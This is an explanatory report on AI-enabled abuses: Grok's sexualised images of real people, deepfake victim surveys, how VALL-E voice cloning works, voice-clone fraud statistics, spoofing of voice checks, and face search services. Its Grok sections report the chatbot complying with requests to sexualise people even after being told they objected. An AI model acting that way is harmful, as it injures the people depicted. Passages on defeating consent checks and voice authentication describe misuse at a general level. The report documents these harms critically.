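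None of the three totals shows how many people were victims or how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its figure includes invented people and adults who asked for pictures of themselves. Users also often made several images of the same person. The 1.8 million figure is the safer one to quote for sexualised images of women. Even by that measure, Grok posted more images in nine days than the number of videos MrDeepFakes had accumulated in five years.

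The independent researcher Genevieve Oh watched the Grok account for 24 hours in early January. According to Nolan, Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, while the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79. The second number leaves out images people made privately with apps and never posted.

### What changed after the restrictions

The surge in sexual images on X subsided. In the days after January 14, Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to show women in bikinis, though Conger and colleagues found that it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

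Grok still produced sexualised images in private chats. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, gave it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, inventing stories in which the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, including 31 in which the reporters had described the person as particularly vulnerable. In one exchange, a reporter said that the man in the photograph had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok produced the images anyway.

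A second round in late January got 29 images from 43 requests. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. The reporters did not test requests for full nudity. They tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused every time, so a chatbot can be built to refuse them. A reporter for The Verge separately got Grok to undress pictures of himself for free, on a website that did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

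Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on Grok's public behaviour after the restrictions. From February 19 to March 27, 2026, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok, sampled at random moments through the day. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images could still be retrieved for 50,041. In 1,526 of those (3.05%), the human review found that a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied one. Excluding the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%.

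The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared directly, because CCDH counted anybody in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, a real person and a picture that complied. They have no comparable data from before January and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. Their study shows that Grok publicly sexualised real people throughout the period, and was still doing so more than a month after X said it had blocked such edits.

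Few of the requests look like nudification when read alone. Users asked for a more open shirt, a thinner fabric, a costume copied from a second picture or a different camera angle. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that searches for nudity or sexual words would miss many of these requests. To catch them, a filter would have to consider the original photograph, the request and the result together.

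In June 2026, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and some of an American elected official, on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. When Oregon and Virginia sued over the images in November, the company replied that users had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly to tighten them, Harrison Dupré reported. That reply was about explicit images of minors and real people. Reuters reporters needed no workaround for the milder images they requested, even though they openly told Grok that the person objected.

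### How many people are affected

Researchers use surveys to estimate how many people have been victims, because counts of images can't show this. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about deepfake pornography, and 2.2% said they had been victims, while 1.8% admitted to victimising others. The survey predates the Grok case and much of the growth in apps.

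*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) surveyed people in several countries, and almost a quarter reported at least one form of sexual abuse involving images. Threats to share intimate pictures were the most common form, and digitally altered pictures were still the least common. The researchers warn that people may not know that someone has made or shared an image of them. Every survey on the subject can therefore miss victims, probably victims of fakes most of all, because a victim of nudification never posed for the picture and may have no reason to suspect that it exists.

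The rates are higher among young people. Thorn surveyed about 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. Among the teenagers, 6% said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes, and 10% said they knew someone who had been. The often quoted figure that one in eight know a victim is for the whole sample, including young adults.

UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports the broadest survey of children, carried out with the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol. In each of eleven countries, interviewers visited households and questioned about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 who used the internet, along with 1,000 parents or carers. In some of the countries, one child in 25 said somebody had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The researchers applied each country's rate to its population of children online and estimated that this had happened to at least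 1.2 million children across the eleven countries.

The household visits make this sample better than most, because it doesn't depend on who chooses to answer an online questionnaire. But one in 25 is only about 40 children out of 1,000, so the true rate in such a country could be between roughly 3% and 5% from sampling error alone. The total also depends on children understanding the question and answering frankly.

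A newer survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, asked about a wider range of experiences. It questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,314 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI images. According to Common Sense Media, a quarter of those who had seen AI pornography said it showed themselves or someone they knew. Together the two figures suggest that about one teenager in nine had seen such images of themselves or someone they knew.

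In a survey reported by The Jerusalem Post, 36.3% of teenagers said that someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without their consent. That is six times Thorn's rate for victims, and three times the share in the Common Sense survey who had seen such images of themselves or anyone they knew. The spread of the technology could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. Until another survey finds a similar rate, the 36.3% is better treated as an outlier than as an estimate for teenagers in general.

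### Victims and makers

Most victims are women and girls. Fontana and colleagues judged 81% of the people sexualised in their sample to be feminine-presenting, and 86% of the conversations targeted one person. Their software classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, about the same share as celebrities. This result is weak because the software chose the right category in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. They consider the private share an underestimate, since some people in other categories may also have been private. But the software could also have classed some people as private who were not.

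Bouchaud's sample suggests a larger share of private people, since the software recognised a public figure in only 6% of Grok's images. However, that percentage covers every kind of image, and the software would miss people known only to a small following.

The people who make these images appear to be mostly men. Fewer than a third of the users who asked Grok for pictures had a profile photo that showed a face, and Bouchaud's software classed 83% of those users as men. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, the 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and just nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases.

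In a survey of more than 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes (Hedrih, 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). Men and younger adults were among the groups more likely to admit it. The true share could be higher, since people have good reason to hide such behaviour.

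Teenagers pictured in these images often know the person who made them. Nearly one in five teenagers in the Common Sense survey had made sexualised AI images or knew someone who had. Nearly two thirds of them said the images showed a friend, an ex or a classmate, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*. The few young people who told Thorn they had made deepfake nudes said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media.

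Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, a project with WIRED, maps 88 known incidents involving students in 28 countries. Its total of 640 children is a minimum, because many of the news reports it draws on gave no number of victims, and reporters never hear of most cases. According to Indicator, the boys involved often seemed unaware of the harm they could cause, and school administrators and police struggled to respond. One case in North America involved more than 60 alleged victims, according to Medeiros and colleagues.

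### Effects on victims

Much of the research on victims concerns real intimate pictures shared without consent. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people for a 2021 study of image-based sexual abuse. According to a summary by Fontana and colleagues, the harm went beyond immediate distress to isolation, a rupture in people's social lives and a sense of threat to their existence. Interviewees also described the harm as endless, since the pictures could resurface at any time.

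Interviews like these are good evidence of what the abuse can do to a person. They can't establish how common each effect is, because people who agree to an interview may have suffered more, or coped better, than those who don't. They also don't show whether a fake does as much harm as a real picture. Victims of nudification don't have their actual bodies exposed, but they couldn't have prevented the abuse by never taking an intimate picture. To measure the harm fakes do, researchers would have to follow victims over time and compare them with similar people who weren't targeted.

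Accounts from victims of nudification resemble the older findings. Indicator reports that the parents of one teenage girl told USA Today that their once sociable daughter had become reclusive and was afraid to go to the grocery store or pharmacy in case other customers had seen the images. Although the images were fake, they showed her real face, so strangers could recognise her.

Some people withdraw from online life before anything has happened to them. When X introduced its editing button, several artists and other users told PetaPixel's readers and their own followers that they would stop posting pictures there. In some of the countries in the UNICEF study, up to two thirds of children said they worried about fake sexual images or videos. However, neither source measures how many people posted less.

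The fear that images will keep circulating is better founded. On January 15, about a week after its sampling period, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised pictures of likely children in its sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reported that some images also remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts containing them. Anyone who had saved a copy could post it again, and a victim has no way to find out who has one.

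## How a short recording becomes a cloned voice

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. The user supplies the recording and types a sentence, and the software produces audio of that voice speaking it. As with fake pictures, a short sample is enough because developers have already trained the model on other people's voices.

Microsoft's VALL-E made the three-second sample famous. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that VALL-E could use three seconds of speech to imitate a speaker it had never been trained on. Newer systems sound better, but many work on the same principle.

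### From sound to tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers that trace the sound wave. VALL-E's recordings have 24,000 of them per second, too many to predict one at a time. The system therefore uses a codec, a program that compresses sound and later rebuilds it. The codec divides each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a table of 1,024 patterns the codec learned in training.

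Each token corrects the ones before it. The first identifies the pattern closest to the sound, the second identifies the one closest to the remaining error, and so on. If the sound were the single number 0.73, the first token might stand for 0.7 and the second for 0.03. The early tokens capture broad properties such as whose voice it is, and the later ones add fine detail. Three seconds of speech become 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 tokens, which the codec can turn back into sound.

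### Continuing the recording

A language model predicts how a sequence continues. Chatbots do this with pieces of words, and VALL-E does it with pieces of sound.

Suppose the sample is the three seconds of the birthday video in which the grandmother asks who wants the first slice. The software converts her words and the new sentence into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The model receives these phonemes and the recording's tokens, and generates the tokens that would probably have followed if she had gone on to say the new sentence.

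Let x be the phonemes, P the tokens of the sample and C the tokens of the new speech. The model estimates

p(C | x, P)

which is the probability of the new tokens given the words and the sample. Training adjusts the model to make this probability as high as possible for real speech. Two networks share the work:

p(C | x, P) = p(C₁ | x, P₁) × p(C₂ | C₁, x, P) × … × p(C₈ | C₁, …, C₇, x, P)

Here C₁ is the sequence made up of the first token of every frame, C₂ the sequence of second tokens, and so on. P₁ is the same first layer of the sample. One network generates C₁ in order of time, with each token depending on the earlier ones:

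p(C₁ | x, P₁) = p(c₁ | x, P₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, P₁) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂, x, P₁) × …

This network also sets the pace of the speech, because it determines how many frames the sentence takes. The other network then fills in the remaining seven layers, one whole layer at a time.

VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. In such recordings, whoever starts a sentence nearly always finishes it, in the same mood and the same room. A sudden change of voice is therefore unlikely, so the model learned to keep the voice constant. It also reproduced the echo in a sample and the anger in a speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues demonstrated these effects with examples but did not measure them. A clip from the birthday party would presumably make the cloned grandmother sound cheerful, with the same kitchen noise in the background.

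One experiment confirmed that the voice comes from the sample. When the researchers withheld the sample from the first network, the clone's similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate stayed at 5.9%.

### How close the copies come

These scores are cosine similarities between embeddings from a speaker recognition network. Two genuine recordings of one person do not score 1, because nobody speaks exactly the same way twice. A clone's score is therefore best compared with the score of a second genuine recording.

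VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor that addressed this problem. The new model normally picks from only the most likely tokens, which avoids most mistakes but can trap it in a loop, such as endless silence. If the chosen token has already appeared too often among the last ten, the software draws again from all possible tokens.

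| System | Speakers | Sample | Clone | Second genuine recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | Audiobook readers | 3 seconds | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| VALL-E | Varied accents | 3 seconds | 0.382 | 0.546 |
| VALL-E | Varied accents | 10 seconds | 0.484 | 0.620 |
| VALL-E 2 | Varied accents | 3 seconds | 0.447 | 0.623 |
| VALL-E 2 | Varied accents | 10 seconds | 0.558 | 0.709 |

The two teams chose their test recordings differently, so comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between systems. Every clone scored below the genuine recording. Clones made from longer samples scored higher, and speakers with varied accents were harder to copy than audiobook readers, who resembled the people in the training data.

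The clones scored better with human listeners than with the software. Chen and colleagues asked 20 native speakers of American English to rate, from 1 to 5, how much a clip sounded like the person in the sample. For 40 audiobook readers, the clones averaged 4.61 and other genuine recordings of the same people averaged 4.13. The clones probably scored higher because they reproduced the mood and room acoustics of the sample, while the readers may have sounded different in their other recordings.

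The researchers called this result "human parity", but it depended on the length of the sample. With three-second samples of people with varied accents, the clones scored 4.42 and the genuine recordings 4.47. With ten-second samples, the clones fell to 3.95 and the genuine recordings rose to 4.74, although the software rated the clones as closer to the real voices than before. A variant of the model that predicts two frames at a time scored 4.26 on the longer samples, still below the genuine recordings. The clones may have done well at three seconds partly because such a short clip gives listeners little to compare.

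Microsoft did not release VALL-E 2 as a product, but other developers have since matched or passed it. ByteDance reported in 2024 that clones from its Seed-TTS system scored 0.762 on an English test of voice similarity, while other genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 0.730. In January 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS for anyone to download, advertising that it can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Companies that sell cloning online rarely publish comparable scores.

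### Three seconds outside the laboratory

The claim that three seconds are enough is true in a limited sense. Current systems can produce a recognisable likeness from a clean three-second recording of one person. Chen and colleagues write that the result depends on the length and quality of the sample and on background noise. They tested recordings of people reading aloud, without other voices in the background.

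ElevenLabs, one of the best-known voice-cloning companies, recommends a minute or two of audio for its quick clones and at least half an hour for its professional ones. Its customers want narration that stays convincing for a whole audiobook, whereas a fraudster may need only one frightened sentence. This difference in use mostly explains why the amount of audio needed ranges from three seconds to half an hour.

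Another popular claim, from the security software company McAfee, is that three seconds of audio are enough for an "85% match". This figure doesn't measure how likely a relative is to be fooled, and it means little without the score that two genuine recordings of the same person would get on the same scale. The listeners who rated VALL-E 2 also didn't know the speakers. A daughter knows how her mother pauses and which words she would never use, but a text-driven clone can reflect those habits only if the person typing the text knows them.

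Most people have posted or appear in a video with more than three seconds of their speech. A voicemail greeting is shorter but often clearer, because it has one speaker close to the microphone. Traditional phone lines remove the higher frequencies, so a clone made from a greeting may sound dull, but a victim who hears it over the phone would expect that. A caller can also record whoever answers. Warnings about silent calls made to collect voices are common, but there is little public evidence that fraudsters do this.

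Having few recordings online may therefore protect a private person less than it seems to. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) point out that public figures have far more audio in circulation, but also better access to lawyers and more cooperation from platforms. They drew on 569 incidents from public databases and 1,067 reports collected directly from people in the United States. These data are useful for finding kinds of harm, but not for estimating how common each one is.

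### Consent checks at voice companies

Voice-cloning companies could require proof that the speaker consents. For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify in March 2025. It concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

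The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the testers easily made these clones from publicly accessible audio.

Descript required users to record a spoken consent statement, and Resemble AI required the first clone to be made from speech recorded live. These checks took more effort to get past, but testers found that both could be defeated. A consent statement is useful only if the company can tell that the speaker is the person whose voice is being cloned, and cheap cloning makes that harder.

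| Company | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Clone made without technical proof of consent |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Harder, but possible to bypass |
| Resemble AI | Live recording for the first clone | Harder, but possible to bypass |

Consumer Reports later presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee, saying that many of the services neither had users read a consent script nor collected information that would identify them. Identifying information would give investigators a lead, though it would not stop a determined fraudster. The test has not been publicly repeated with the same six products, so its results describe what the companies did in March 2025 and may not match what they do now.

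Stricter checks would also not cover software that people run on their own computers. Sharma and colleagues list several such programs that are free and note that their quality has caught up with the best systems. Resemble AI itself released a cloning model called Chatterbox for free download in 2025. Once somebody has downloaded such a model, they can clone a voice from a recording without going through a company. Consent checks can still deter casual misuse, such as a prank by a classmate who would not bother to install anything.

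### The family-emergency call

In January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number. She thought she heard her 15-year-old daughter, who was away skiing, sobbing that she had messed up. A man then said he had the girl and would harm her if DeStefano called the police. He demanded $1 million, then lowered the demand to $50,000 in cash.

While DeStefano kept the man talking, other mothers at the studio phoned the emergency services and her husband. A dispatcher suggested that the call might be an AI scam, but DeStefano did not believe it, because she was certain she recognized her daughter's voice and even her way of crying. She calmed down only after speaking to her daughter, who was safe with her father. DeStefano paid nothing. That June, she told a Senate subcommittee about the call.

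The call shows why this kind of fraud works. The familiar voice speaks for only a few seconds and in distress, when anyone would sound unlike themselves. A second person then takes over, so the scammers never need the clone to answer questions. The threat gives the victim a reason not to hang up and check. In milder versions, the second person claims to be a lawyer or police officer and says the victim's grandchild has caused a car accident and needs bail.

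It is less clear that DeStefano heard a clone. No public recording of the call exists, so nobody can test whether the voice was AI-made or belonged to an accomplice. Families received such calls long before voice cloning. A stranger would sob "Grandma, it's me", and the grandmother would supply a grandchild's name. The call seems to have felt real to DeStefano, but her certainty afterwards is weak evidence that the voice was cloned.

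Investigators can do better when a recording survives. Sharma and colleagues mention a high school athletic director who used voice cloning to fabricate racist remarks by the school's principal. This happened in Maryland in early 2024, and the clip circulated widely online. Experts who examined it for the police found traces of AI generation. The principal, until then a private person, received threats over words he had never spoken. The case also shows that a voice clone can ruin someone's reputation without anyone losing money.

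### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

Most of the $893 million often quoted in reports about voice cloning has little to do with cloned relatives. Investment scams, in which criminals use AI to write messages to many victims at once or to fake celebrity endorsements, account for $632 million, or 71%. The category for romance scams and other frauds on personal trust, which includes family-emergency calls, accounts for 626 of the complaints and $19 million. The FBI puts losses to what it calls distress scams at just over $5 million.

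Even that smaller figure does not measure cloned voices. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information reported refers to AI, and nobody has to establish that AI was involved. The AI figures would therefore miss a grandmother who heard a clone but took it for a good impersonator. They would also include complaints that wrongly blamed AI for an accomplice's sobbing, and would seem to include those about a fake investment in an "AI trading robot".

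SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and PPC Land also considers it almost certainly an undercount. They are probably right about AI fraud in general, since few victims can tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received. But the cases behind the figure are unconfirmed, so it is not a guaranteed minimum. For cloned voices in particular, the reported losses could be too high or too low.

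The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has larger but even less specific figures. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Reports Imposter Scam Losses Hit $3.5 Billion in 2025*. About a million people reported such a scam, and roughly four in five of them lost nothing (Quartz, 2026). The median loss among the rest was $700. Their average loss was about $17,500 ($3.5 billion divided by some 200,000 people), so a small number of very large losses make up most of the total.

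The FTC sorts these reports by whom the scammer claimed to be, such as a bank, not by whether a voice was cloned. Most of them probably don't involve imitating a particular person, since a scammer can pose as a bank by text message without using a voice.

The trend doesn't reveal much either. Losses to imposters recorded by the FTC rose by about 19% in 2025, from $2.95 billion in 2024, while losses to all fraud rose by more than a quarter, from $12.5 billion to about $16 billion. The slower growth in imposter losses might suggest that cloned voices weren't driving a surge in fraud, but family-emergency calls could have multiplied within such a large category without visibly changing its total.

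Many victims never report a fraud. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones (*Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). The FBI and FTC totals can't simply be added together, because the FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies.

The prevalence of cloned-voice fraud is therefore unknown, though companies have published estimates. In 2023, McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries and reported that one in four had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. One in ten said it had happened to them. A 2024 survey for the British bank Starling found that 28% of adults in the United Kingdom believed they had been targeted in the past year.

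If one in ten American adults had been targeted, that would be about 26 million people. In 2025, the FBI received 626 complaints that mentioned AI in the category that includes family-emergency scams. The survey could still be right, because the two numbers cover different periods and most people who hang up on a fraudster never tell the FBI. But respondents were no better able than DeStefano to tell how a voice was made, and some may have counted any robotic sales call. Both surveys are therefore better evidence of how many people suspect they have heard a cloned voice than of how many have heard one.

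A more reliable estimate would need recordings. With the callers' consent, phone companies or banks could keep a sample of reported scam calls for specialists to examine. Until then, it is reasonable to say that cloned-voice fraud happens and the tools for it are cheap, but that nobody knows whether it makes up most family-emergency scam calls or only a few.

### Voices and faces as passwords

Some banks and other organisations let customers prove who they are by speaking on the phone. The system accepts callers if the embedding of their voice is close enough to a stored one.

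Speaker recognition works well when nobody is trying to fool it. The network that Wang and colleagues used to score their clones had error rates between 0.4% and 1% in three standard tests. These are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of wrong speakers accepted equals the share of right speakers rejected. But the wrong speakers in these tests are other people talking normally, so the low error rates don't show that the network is secure against software built to imitate the right speaker.

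Voice checks performed much worse in tests with synthetic speech. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which it got past the checks on the messaging app WeChat and on Amazon's Alexa. In 2023, two computer scientists at the University of Waterloo altered cloned speech to evade detection and reported success rates of up to 99% within six attempts against the systems they tested. Their success varied widely, and a single four-second attempt against Amazon's call-centre service worked about 10% of the time. Companies have updated their defences since then, but cloning has also improved.

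The weakness isn't limited to one product. A password protects an account because only its owner knows it and can replace it. A voice is hard to replace, and it isn't secret, because people speak in front of strangers every day. The grandmother in the birthday video exposed hers by talking near a camera. Faces are at least as public, and Reality Defender needed only public footage to get past the Sora app's face check.

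Unlocking a phone with a face is safer than identifying a caller by voice, mainly because many phones measure the face's depth with infrared light, which a flat picture can't imitate, and because a thief also needs to have the phone. A bank that listens to a caller has only the sound, but it can also require something the customer holds, such as a registered device, so that a good clone is not enough.

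The theft of biometric records is also harder to remedy than the theft of passwords. A bank can switch to a different network that computes new embeddings, so the stolen ones would no longer work for logging in there. But the customer would still have the same voice, and anyone with a recording of it could clone it again.

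## Identifying and locating strangers from photos, voices and writing

Face search compares a stranger's face with millions or billions of stored ones to identify the person. Other AI tools can estimate where someone took a photograph, or connect an anonymous account to a name. People can't reliably avoid this by posting nothing, because friends, clubs and employers publish pictures and facts about them.

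### How face search works

The operator first has to build a database. A program called a crawler visits web pages and saves the photographs on them, a practice called scraping. Other software finds the faces in each photograph, so one class picture can add thirty faces. A neural network turns each face into an embedding, which the database stores with the address of the page it came from.

To identify somebody, a user uploads a photograph. The same network computes an embedding from it, and the software ranks the stored faces by similarity. ROC (2025), an American face recognition company, reports that its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds in a government test. The user gets a list of similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The database doesn't need to contain names, because the linked page often includes one in a caption or a staff list. The child in the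 birthday video could turn up because a football club once published a team photo with names underneath.

### How often it finds the right person

The best public measurements of face recognition software come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the laboratory has collected itself. NIST reports that the main collection in its 2019 test held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

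These searches can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone.

Facial recognition software rarely misses the right person when it works with mugshots, which show a face from the front in even light. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in early 2023 software from the French company Idemia found the right person among 12 million in 99.88% of searches. In the July 2024 results, software from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

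Most of the recent progress has been on harder pictures. Slides by ROC on NIST's one-to-one tests show that mugshot accuracy barely changed over the three years to April 2025, while errors on photographs from border checks fell by about a third. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said in August that it had cut its own errors in a border category by more than 40% in a year. Vendors choose which of NIST's many categories to advertise, but larger gains on border photographs are plausible because those photographs left more room for improvement.

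Face recognition programs usually make more mistakes with a stranger's snapshot than with a posed photo. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gave an example from NIST's tests in 2020: one leading program had an error rate of 0.1% on good mugshots and 9.3% on pictures of people "in the wild". Programs have improved since, but a face that covers only a few dozen pixels still has little detail for them to compare. Security camera images can also be blurry and low-resolution, and people wear sunglasses. According to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), researchers began studying these conditions partly because of documented wrongful arrests.

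Accuracy also differs between demographic groups, and the gap is much wider for false positives than for misses. According to ID Tech Wire, NIST's 2019 study of 189 programs found that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. In database searches, African American women were the most likely to be falsely matched.

A British test shows what this can mean in use. Police in the United Kingdom search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs, running an estimated 25,000 searches a month. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published results for the program they used, made by the company Cognitec. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates:

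| People searched for | False positive rate | Per 10,000 searches for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

These rates apply to a lower threshold setting, and the laboratory said the problem arose in "a limited set of circumstances". A stricter threshold would reduce false positives for everyone but give the police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody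 had told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office said it had since bought a new program with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

### The arithmetic of a large search

The earlier example of a search for the birthday child's face follows a simple formula. If a database holds N faces of other people, and each comparison has a probability f of giving a false match, then

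expected false matches = N × f

Searching a database of 50 million faces with a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 50 false matches. If the person is in the database, the right face may be among about 51 results, but otherwise every result is wrong.

The chance of at least one false match, assuming the comparisons are independent, is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate for a single comparison is one in a million, the chance of at least one false match in a search of 50 million faces is practically 100%. At one in a billion, that chance falls to about 4.9%, and the expected number of false matches to 0.05. The false positive rates that NIST and the British laboratory report are for whole searches, so they can't be used as the rate for a single comparison.

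The model treats every pair of strangers as equally likely to match. But siblings resemble each other more than strangers do, and the British figures show how much the rate can vary with ethnicity and sex, so a single average rate will be too low for some people and too high for others.

It also ignores ranking. Given a clear photograph, the right person usually scores higher than any lookalike, so a user who checks only the top few results may never see the other 50. But larger databases contain better lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images From Large Galleries?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the scores of the wrong faces rose as the number of people grew, while the scores of correct matches hardly changed. If the top result is a stranger, a witness or detective who then compares the photographs by eye is looking at the closest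 lookalike out of millions of people.

The most important missing information is whether the person is in the database at all. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a possible check for databases with several pictures of each person, based on where the top candidate's other pictures rank. If the match is correct, those pictures should also tend to rank near the top, whereas a stranger may resemble the searched face by chance in only one picture. The method worked on mugshots, blurred pictures and pictures of people in sunglasses, but only with newer face recognition networks.

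### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview AI, an American company, sells face search mainly to police and other government agencies. The reporter Kashmir Hill brought it to wide attention in The New York Times in January 2020, when it had collected about three billion images from social networks and other websites. It reported 30 billion in 2023 and more than 50 billion by 2025. These are the company's own figures, and they count images, so one person may appear in hundreds. At one false match per million comparisons, searching 50 billion faces would produce 50,000 wrong results, so a search that large needs a much lower false match rate to be useful.

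Lee and colleagues recount that by 2021, police departments in many American cities had reportedly used Clearview, including to identify Black Lives Matter protesters. Some people with access have used it for private purposes. Before the company limited its customers, it let investors and their friends try the app, and the billionaire John Catsimatidis used it to identify a man his daughter was dining with. In 2024, a police officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after an audit found that some of his searches were personal.

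Clearview tells police to treat its results as leads, but they haven't always done so. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant for thefts in Louisiana, a state Reid said he had never visited. A Louisiana sheriff's office had relied on a Clearview match. Reid spent about six days in jail before the authorities dropped the case. In this kind of error, the software returns a lookalike and an officer fails to check something simple, such as where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

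Other face recognition systems have led to similar cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail because of a false match. She is white, although most known victims are not. It also describes a chain of stores whose staff confronted or banned customers after false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Nobody knows how many such errors occur, because people turned away from a shop or questioned by police may never learn that face recognition software had misidentified them.

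PimEyes offers a similar face search to the public. Two Polish programmers started it in 2017. Anyone can search, but seeing the links to the matching pages requires a subscription, which cost about $30 a month in 2022. Its owner said in 2023 that it had nearly three billion faces. PimEyes says it leaves out social networks, so it finds people on news sites, company pages, blogs and pornography sites. Its rules allow users to search only for themselves, but the site has not required proof that the uploaded face is theirs.

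Users have openly ignored the rule. In 2023, a TikTok account attracted a large audience by using face search to name strangers from viral videos as entertainment. Hill interviewed a man who used PimEyes to find the real names of women in pornographic videos. Also in 2023, PimEyes began blocking searches for children, using software that estimates age from the face. This check would probably protect the birthday child, but it might not protect a teenager who looks older.

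### Smart glasses

Searching for a face with a phone takes some effort, and the searcher has to point a camera. In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a way around both obstacles with a project called I-XRAY. They wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a small camera in the frame, and streamed video from them to Instagram. A computer program detected faces in the stream, searched for them on PimEyes, and used a language model to work out a name from the matching pages. It then looked up the name on websites that sell personal records and sent any home address, phone number and names of relatives it found to the wearer's phone.

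In their video, the students greeted strangers on public transport as if they had met before. They did not release the program, and they published instructions explaining how people could remove themselves from the services it used. The demonstration did not measure how often I-XRAY named the wrong person, and viewers can't infer the error rate from the successes in an edited video. But each part of the system was already on sale to the public, and the students mainly connected them.

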